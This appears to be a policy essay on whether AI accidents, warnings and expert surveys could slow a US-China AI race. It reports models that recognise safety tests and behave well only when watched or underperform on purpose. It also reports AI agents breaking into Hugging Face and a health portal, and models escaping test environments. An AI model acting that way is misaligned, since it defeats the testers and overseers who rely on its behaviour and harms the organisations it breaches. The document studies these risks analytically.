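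An accident gives people new evidence about a danger, but polls on nuclear power show that even a famous accident can have a slow or surprising effect on opinion. According to Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, American support for new plants took three years to drop after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Americans' confidence in the safety of nuclear plants rose. Their support for nuclear energy dipped slightly but was higher by the autumn. Bisconti is a polling consultancy, and its figures cannot separate the effects of the accidents from those of other events, such as the energy crisis of 1979. But the figures fit the idea that people judge an accident partly by whether they think it could happen to them.

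### What tests can show when a model knows it is being tested

If governments can test AI systems safely, they can learn how dangerous the systems are without waiting for accidents. But some models can tell a test from ordinary use. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) explains that if a model behaves cautiously only when it recognises that it is being tested, its test results make it look safer than it is.

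If a dangerous model can recognise a safety test and behave well, a pass becomes much weaker evidence of safety, though a failure remains strong evidence of danger. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safe model passes a test 99 per cent of the time and a dangerous one passes 10 per cent of the time. A state that puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 30 per cent should lower it to 4 per cent after a pass. Now suppose a dangerous model has an 80 per cent chance of recognising the test and behaving well. It then passes 82 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the state's estimate only to 26 per cent. A failure still raises the estimate to 89 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for a model that cannot recognise tests.

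Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews research showing that leading models recognise tests more often than chance, and that models shift towards what they take to be the aim of their training when they think someone is observing them. But a model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. The review cites a 2025 study of 25 models, in which only five showed a difference of more than 1 per cent in how readily they complied with requests depending on whether they thought they were being observed. Another study found that models which say they are being tested do not behave very differently as a result.

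Testers also cannot measure evaluation awareness as a single quantity and correct for it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found at least three weakly linked traits. Of 15 correlations between different ways of measuring awareness, one was statistically significant. A model that scores low on one measure may still be adjusting its behaviour in a way that another measure would catch.

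*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* distinguishes a model's awareness that its abilities are being tested from awareness that its safety is being tested. Researchers can suppress test awareness by altering a model's internal activity. The distinction matters because this can reduce total awareness without reducing the part that affects safety.

Tests of what a model can do are less open to doubt when the model succeeds. Completing a dangerous task shows that the model is capable of it, whether or not it detected the test, but a failure may reflect either inability or deliberate underperformance.

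Two states can therefore disagree about what a pass means even if they both trust the laboratory that ran the test. If the sceptical state assumes that models cannot recognise tests, a pass in the example above lowers its estimate from 1 to 0.1 per cent. If the worried state assumes that they usually can, the same pass leaves its estimate at 26 per cent, and it will want to see how the model behaves when the model has no reason to suspect a test.

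## Whether accidents and warnings change what states do

A government can become much more worried about AI after an accident or warning and still not slow down. It will slow down only if its leaders learn what happened, the danger they perceive rises above the switching point, and, usually, they expect the rival to slow down too. A state that would be safer holding back alone doesn't need to expect this of its rival.

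### Where the chain can break

AI companies often learn of accidents before governments do, because many accidents begin on the companies' own computers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo says that before the United States and China could warn each other, each would need a system that makes big AI companies report serious incidents. Without such a system, a leader may hear about an accident late, or hear only the company's account of it.

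Leaders who do hear of an accident may not become worried enough to stop racing. In the RAND game with the numbers used so far, a state gains 16 on average by racing. If an accident quadruples the danger it perceives, from 3 to 12, it still races.

An accident can also make racing more attractive. When an AI system breaks into a company's network, a government learns that AI is hard to control, but also that it would make a powerful weapon. Suppose the break-in raises a state's perceived danger from 10 to 20, but also raises the value it places on coming first rather than second from 80 to 120. The gain from racing then rises from 16 to 24. A perceived danger of 20 would have restrained the state before, but it is now less than the gain, so the state keeps racing. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that AI attacks were coming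 from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

A frightened state can also keep racing because it doubts that its rival will hold back, and two states that have raced for years have little reason to trust each other. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to hold back, the perceived danger has to pass 32, twice the switching point, before either stops.

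### Two predictions about warning accidents

Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters that do not threaten humanity's existence, will not slow the race to AGI because the winner will still take everything. A state that expects its rival to deploy faces the same shared loss whether it leads or follows, so a higher estimate of that loss does not change its choice. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that people become more impatient as the risk of extinction rises, and so invest less in reducing it.

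Abraham and colleagues note that small accidents could bring a public backlash that stalls development, whether or not the government itself has become more worried.

Tan's model can treat a public backlash as a cost that falls only on the state that deploys. In the earlier example, with a deployment cost of 10 and an 80 per cent chance of safety, leading beats following once the system is worth 12.5. If angry voters add 5 to the government's cost, that threshold rises to 18.75. Both governments face the higher threshold only if both publics protest. If only one does, the other government's threshold stays at 12.5, and it has less reason to fear that its rival will deploy first.

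Tan's prediction also depends on each state expecting the other to deploy. An accident bad enough to change that expectation would make the size of the loss matter again. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, takes a similar view of military AI in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, where he expects deadly mistakes to keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider."

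### Why it matters that everybody saw it

A private warning may convince a state of the danger, but the state learns nothing about its rival's beliefs. Two states could each get the same alarming test result in secret and still race, because each assumes the other doubts the danger.

If the same failure happens in public, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that each state knows the other saw it and knows that the other knows this. Neither has to guess whether the other was warned. An alert over a direct line between the two governments would have the same effect if the receiving government acknowledged it, so the public doesn't have to know.

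Common knowledge of an accident makes joint restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Both states racing is still a stable outcome in the RAND game. The two governments may also agree on what happened but disagree about how dangerous it was.

A public statement can reveal how many people share a worry even if it contains no new evidence about AI. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. Some of the signers had probably been worried for years, but the letter let politicians see how many scientists shared that worry. It gave them much less information about whether China would slow down.

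### What followed three earlier scares

States have changed course after frightening events before, though seldom on everything that frightened them.

| Event | Agreement or pause | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A direct line between Washington and Moscow, June 1963; a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones, August 1963 | The American nuclear stockpile grew until 1967 and the Soviet one until 1986 |
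| Chernobyl reactor explosion, April 1986 | A treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, September 1986 | France kept building reactors, and the last one at Chernobyl ran until December 2000 |
| Bird-flu experiments, 2011, and accidents in American government laboratories, 2014 | A pause by the researchers, January 2012 to January 2013; an American funding pause, October 2014 to December 2017 | Research that did not depend on American public money |

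The Cuban missile crisis comes closest to a case in which two rivals both saw the danger. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had come close to nuclear war, and each knew that the other understood this. The direct line they set up afterward did not require either side to give up any weapons, and the test ban limited them only slightly more, because both could continue testing underground. Within two years of the ban, China, which had not signed it, tested its first bomb. The crisis may not have been the main cause of the ban, since talks had begun in 1958 and people in many countries were already angry about radioactive fallout.

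After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union told the world nothing for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a treaty that required them to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The effect on the pace of nuclear power varied by country. Italians voted against nuclear power in November 1987 and shut their last reactors in 1990, much as the backlash prediction would suggest. But giving up reactors did not give a rival of Italy's a decisive advantage, and cheap oil and expensive construction were slowing the industry elsewhere anyway.

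Two pauses in virus research began without an outbreak. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made a dangerous bird flu spread between ferrets, and the scientists agreed to stop the work for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year. In 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two other viruses. It could act quickly because it controlled the funding and no foreign power could win a race by continuing. It lifted the pause three years later and introduced a special review for such experiments.

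Both nuclear scares led to an agreement on communication within eight months. When states did agree to slow something down, stopping put them at little disadvantage to their rivals. But three famous cases are a poor sample, because people easily forget scares that led to nothing.

### What the AI companies changed in 2026

In July, nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents ran on OpenAI models, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal, according to VOA. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

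The companies' public statements changed quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for much more, including independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one (Axios, republished in Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

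OpenAI's leaders answered the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as companies proved their safeguards, which is close to what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by how accurately a model predicts text. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories calculate this differently. Rivals would therefore struggle to tell whether others were keeping to the limit.

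Both companies also moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in August. At Anthropic, according to UA.News, dozens of engineers who had worked on model capabilities now work on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move. It is hard to judge how large a shift this is without knowing how many people each company employs on capabilities.

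The slowdowns were short. Heath reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

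If the American lead over China is six to nine months, a six-week delay equals 15 to 23 per cent of it. The loss of progress is smaller than that because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the safeguards by January.

OpenAI's September pause looks more like a repair than a decision to slow AI development. The company had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and restarted training on 1 October. Three weeks later, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several more vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

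Amodei said that no safety incident had caused Anthropic's delay. The year's intrusions may have influenced him, but he gave more weight to the next model's abilities. Ya Libnan reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Another explanation is financial. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slower development suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and its share price rose by 16 per cent on the day Amodei published his essay. That same day a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index, so investors may not have been rewarding the delay. But they do not seem to have punished it, and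 a delay that costs a company little is weak evidence that the company is afraid of advanced AI.

OpenAI's decision not to go public this year while it continues its safety work may be more costly, and so more convincing. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report this decision and the obstacles to a joint slowdown, including competition, profit and opposition from President Trump.

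David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks the companies want rules that large firms can afford to follow and start-ups can't. That suspicion is reasonable for the proposals, especially since Amodei has not said how capable a model must be before the rules apply to it. The suspicion explains the pauses less well, because a company that delays its own model gains no protection from smaller rivals. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is public.

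Companies that want to slow down together may not be free to do so, because competition law could treat their agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. If a law required every American company to slow down, it would remove this problem and each company would know what its domestic rivals were going to do, but the law would not bind China.

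### What the American government changed

Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei first called for one, and his position hardly changed for the rest of September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on 24 September, as he prepared to meet President Xi Jinping of China in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Five days later the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. By the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan.

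The government had shown some concern before the intrusions. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model proved capable of cyberattacks in the spring, and that in June Trump signed an executive order meant to give officials a better view of models before their release. A demonstration of what AI could do to an enemy may therefore have influenced the government at least as much as the later accidents.

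In mid-November, technical failures at Microsoft, Chase Bank, air traffic control and the National Security Agency gave ordinary Americans a reason to pay attention. A nationwide halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts thought the likely cause was companies rushing to fix software flaws that AI tools had found. The top American intelligence official said the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack. Both accounts could be true, since installing a rushed fix is a form of maintenance.

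The public reaction resembled the backlash that Abraham and colleagues describe. According to AP (2026), even firm allies of Trump accused his administration of lying or hiding the true cause, while he said that "things like that happen." On 19 November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the official in charge of cybersecurity policy, but there are several explanations for this. One person familiar with the decision said that Cairncross lacked the right credentials, while Axios reported that he left on good terms so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats take control of the chamber in January.

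The anger did not slow AI development. Trump continued to promote new data centres, although voters from both parties had opposed their unlimited growth in the midterm elections earlier that month. The outages cannot explain those votes, which came first, and many complaints about data centres concern noise and pollution. The outages also do not seem to have led the government to spend more on protection. On the day Cairncross left, senators questioned Trump's nominee to lead the country's main civilian cybersecurity agency about proposed cuts to its budget and staff.

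Trump's language did change. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", and said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins. He has also said he is open to reasonable regulation, though not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value, as Frudd reports. The intrusions, the outages, the lost elections and a wish to show results from his trip could each explain the softer tone, but they came too close together to separate their effects.

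So far Tan's prediction fits the American government's conduct better than the backlash prediction, but this is a weak test because the 2026 accidents did far less damage than the disasters Tan has in mind, and a backlash can take time. Italy voted on nuclear power a year and a half after Chernobyl. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has already called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

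### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have made the most progress on communication, as governments did after the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

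By 26 September, the US and Chinese governments had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology and the date of the next exchange. The White House promised that exchange "by November" and China "in November". The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and the Greek news site InfoCom noted that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

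Those gaps are difficult to fill. Triolo thinks the governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to do so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold that high would leave many warnings unreported, including most break-ins that do no lasting damage.

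Bessent said the two sides would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists sharing good practice for testing advanced models among the aims. After the meeting, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement after the talks included that agreement, and KJZZ reported no details of the joint guardrails. None of these reports mentions a separate session of the dialogue or an incident channel in operation.

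China has publicly responded more warmly to joint safety work than Trump has. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. These are only words so far, and China has other reasons for saying them. China trails the United States, so it would gain ground from any agreement that slowed the United States more. It also wants to prevent new US export controls, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero calls Trump "Xi's best option" for that in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

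The American measure most likely to affect the pace of AI development was aimed at China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The restrictions may slow Chinese development, but they do nothing to slow American laboratories. The Chinese government, already sceptical of American motives, could easily take them as proof that Washington intends to win the race.

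Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the two countries can manage, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still expects the dialogue to help both governments understand the risks. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

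## What AI researchers believe about the danger

A government that distrusts what AI companies say about the danger can ask the people who study and build the technology. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that they "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Surveys confirm that some researchers believe this, but estimates range from almost zero to near certainty and depend partly on how the question is asked.

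### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It kept the questions nearly the same in the first three rounds, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers considered what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher saw a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run result, such as human extinction, and a 20 per cent chance of an extremely good one.

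In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, about 15 per cent of those it reached. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68 per cent of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Almost half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

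For the main question about extinction, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Kestin and Soares adapted this question for their Harvard audience.

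Other respondents saw different versions of the question. One asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent. This and the main question's median make little sense together, because the main question includes every such case and should get an answer at least as high. A third version asked only about the next hundred years, and the median was again 5 per cent. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

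AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites the similar answers to different wordings as evidence that the result is robust. Those answers do show that the 5 per cent figure doesn't depend on a single phrase. But if naming a cause can double the median, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys means very little.

That matters for the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes their views in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, gives figures from an unnamed December 2024 survey, probably this one. In that survey, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 per cent or lower, the median was 10 per cent, and a quarter put it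 at 25 per cent or higher, with some at 100 per cent.

The median seems to have doubled since 2023, but it has not changed if the figures come from the question about losing control of AI, which also had a median of 10 per cent in 2023.

Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. How much this disagreement matters depends on what a government has to decide. The hypothetical state with no rival would spend $14.3 billion on safety if it believed a researcher who put the danger at 25 per cent, which is less than twice what it would spend if it believed one who put it at 1 per cent.

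Researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 10 and 25 per cent would, however, give conflicting advice on racing. In the RAND game, with a gain of 16 from racing and a loss of 100 from catastrophe, their estimates translate into perceived dangers of 1, 10 and 25. A state would race if it accepted either of the two lower estimates. If it accepted the highest, it would hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. A government that chooses its own advisers can therefore find respectable support for either policy.

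### Experts and experienced forecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but few have a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters, who have such a record. Its 2022 tournament included questions about AI but did not bring the two groups to agreement. The institute now also runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

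The panel answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians. In both projects, a catastrophe means AI causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
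| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

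The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. The experts in the 2022 tournament had specialised in the risks they were forecasting, whereas the 2026 panel draws on a much wider group. The experts' estimate may therefore have fallen only because the institute asked different people, so the narrower gap is not good evidence that the two groups are coming to agree. The superforecasters barely changed their estimate for 2100 but raised the one for 2030 tenfold, even though only half as much time was left for a catastrophe to happen.

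### What the two sides disagree about

In its 2023 project, the institute examined why its concerned group put the risk from AI at 20 per cent and its sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The concerned group were all experts in the field and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

Both the sceptics and the concerned participants expected powerful AI to arrive this century, so a difference on that point does not explain their disagreement about the danger. The median sceptic saw a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant saw an 88 per cent chance. The 2026 panel shows a similar pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median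 superforecaster expects artificial general intelligence in 2047, if it comes this century, and the median expert in 2050, yet the superforecasters are about half as worried as the experts.

The two groups in 2023 differed more about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics gave 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The groups gave similar estimates of the danger over the next thousand years. The concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics 30 per cent. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over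 the centuries.

This helps explain why new evidence has resolved so little of the disagreement. The participants searched for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

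Researchers also disagree about whether a capable system would pursue harmful aims. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two broad camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

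Some researchers would probably worry more if they read more about safety, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects. Not all the experts unfamiliar with safety dismissed the danger, since 78 per cent of the whole group agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research. In 2016, 12 per cent of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was quite likely to be right, and 26 per cent thought it quite unlikely. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe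 and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see unreleased systems but also have a financial interest in the idea that their work will change everything. The interviews are useful for learning how researchers reason, but 25 people are too few to establish how common each view is. Krueger now runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

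Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on what people expect governments to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agree that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

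Forecasters who give a low risk of disaster may therefore be assuming that somebody will act to prevent it. One of Hanania's readers points out that a low forecast is then no argument against regulation, since the forecaster may be counting on regulation. If a government races because the forecast is low, it removes some of the preventive action that kept the forecast low.

### What counts as a catastrophe

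Some apparent disagreements disappear when the definitions are compared. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning the group's views. In late 2025, 272 experts from several countries judged 24 kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, false information and the concentration of power. They gave 18 of the 24 risks each a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if things carried on as usual.

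The Delphi study counts any event that kills more than a million people or causes more than $100 billion in financial losses, so its result is less alarming than it sounds beside the panel's 0.3 per cent by 2030. A large cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone. The next table shows how much the threshold varies.

| Who answered | What counts | Period | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
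| Experts, 2026 panel | At least 50 deaths or $100bn in damage from one AI-driven event | by 2050 | 62% |
| Experts, Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths or $100bn in losses | 2025–2030 | over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Experts, 2026 panel | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | by 2100 | 5% |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | by 2100 | 3% |
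| Researchers, AI Impacts 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | no limit | 5% |

Superforecasters sometimes give a higher figure than the experts. They put the chance of the smallest event in the table at 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the experts and 35 per cent for the public.

Disempowerment is the hardest outcome to fit into these definitions. The 2023 study of disagreement counted only extinction or the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. An AI that took control, ran a booming economy and kept some people alive would not count, although many worried researchers expect something of that kind. The study also asked a simpler question, how likely it was that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median estimate was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per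 cent. The sceptics' median was about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's was less than twice theirs.

### Whether anyone has asked where the threshold lies

Researchers' views about how society will respond are relevant to how powerful AI must be to cause a catastrophe, because better precautions raise that threshold. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive don't show where the threshold is. Views about whether AI will have harmful aims mostly concern how likely a catastrophe is once AI passes the threshold, and definitions of catastrophe concern the size of the loss.

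The clearest dispute about where the threshold for danger lies concerns what an AI could do in the physical world. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he can easily imagine a smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. If Larsen is right, a system that can only talk may cross the threshold once it is clever enough. Xing's objection suggests a higher threshold, or at least a much lower chance of success. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that nobody can prove or disprove predictions this vague.

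None of the surveys described here includes a question about the level of capability at which a catastrophe becomes likely, and it can't be inferred from a researcher's overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent. One thinks AI has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability but would certainly cause a catastrophe if it did. The other is sure that AI will reach that level but thinks the chance of a catastrophe would then be 10 per cent. Rapid progress should sharply raise the first researcher's estimate but not change the second's.

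The 2026 panel came closest to asking this, because its experts answered for two levels of AI capability. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
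| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts think danger rises with capability. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30 per cent in the slow one. But even if AI becomes as good as the best humans, the median expert is 90 per cent confident that no such catastrophe will happen by 2100. If crossing the threshold means that a catastrophe is more likely than not, this expert apparently puts the threshold above the best human performance, given the precautions people are likely to take.

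That reading is only approximate, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 with little detail about how capable it will be afterwards, and the experts could assume any precautions they liked. To ask about the threshold properly, researchers would describe several levels of capability, hold the precautions fixed and ask experts for the probability of catastrophe at each level. Two states could then see whether their experts disagreed about where the threshold lies or about what happens beyond it.

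### How far to trust the answers

Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey responded, so its results could be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to answer. In a discussion of the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimates that if they were three times as likely to take part, the share of the whole field who put the risk at 10 per cent or more would be about 20 per cent, down from roughly 40 per cent in the survey. Grace and colleagues tested for differences between those who answered and those who did not, but such tests work best for traits that appear in a researcher's public record, unlike worry about AI.

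The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These people might expect powerful AI sooner, but they could be either more or less afraid of it.

Wording affects forecasts of progress even more than forecasts of disaster. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

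Very small probabilities are harder still. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write "1 per cent" or "5 per cent" to mean "small". In one experiment with members of the public, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction fell from 5 per cent to about 1 in 15 million when the question included the odds of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Researchers may be better with numbers, but the AI Impacts survey also let people write any figure, without such comparisons. If the chance were 1 in 15 million, the lone state in the earlier example would spend nothing on safety.

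Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk in their model partly on the share of researchers who see at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. That share measures how many researchers are worried, and it cannot be converted into a probability of disaster without their individual estimates. The 2023 mean estimate of 16.2 per cent is close to 15, but respondents were estimating the danger from AI in whatever future they expected, including futures in which states hold back. The risk in the model should be the danger if states race, which is probably higher than the danger respondents were estimating.

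The best surveys are also out of date. The researchers who answered in December 2024 had not seen any of the accidents of 2026, and the panel finished its answers on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The news site Cybernews ran a more recent but small poll of 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, but nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Without an earlier poll of the same kind, it is unclear from these figures whether the accidents changed anyone's mind.

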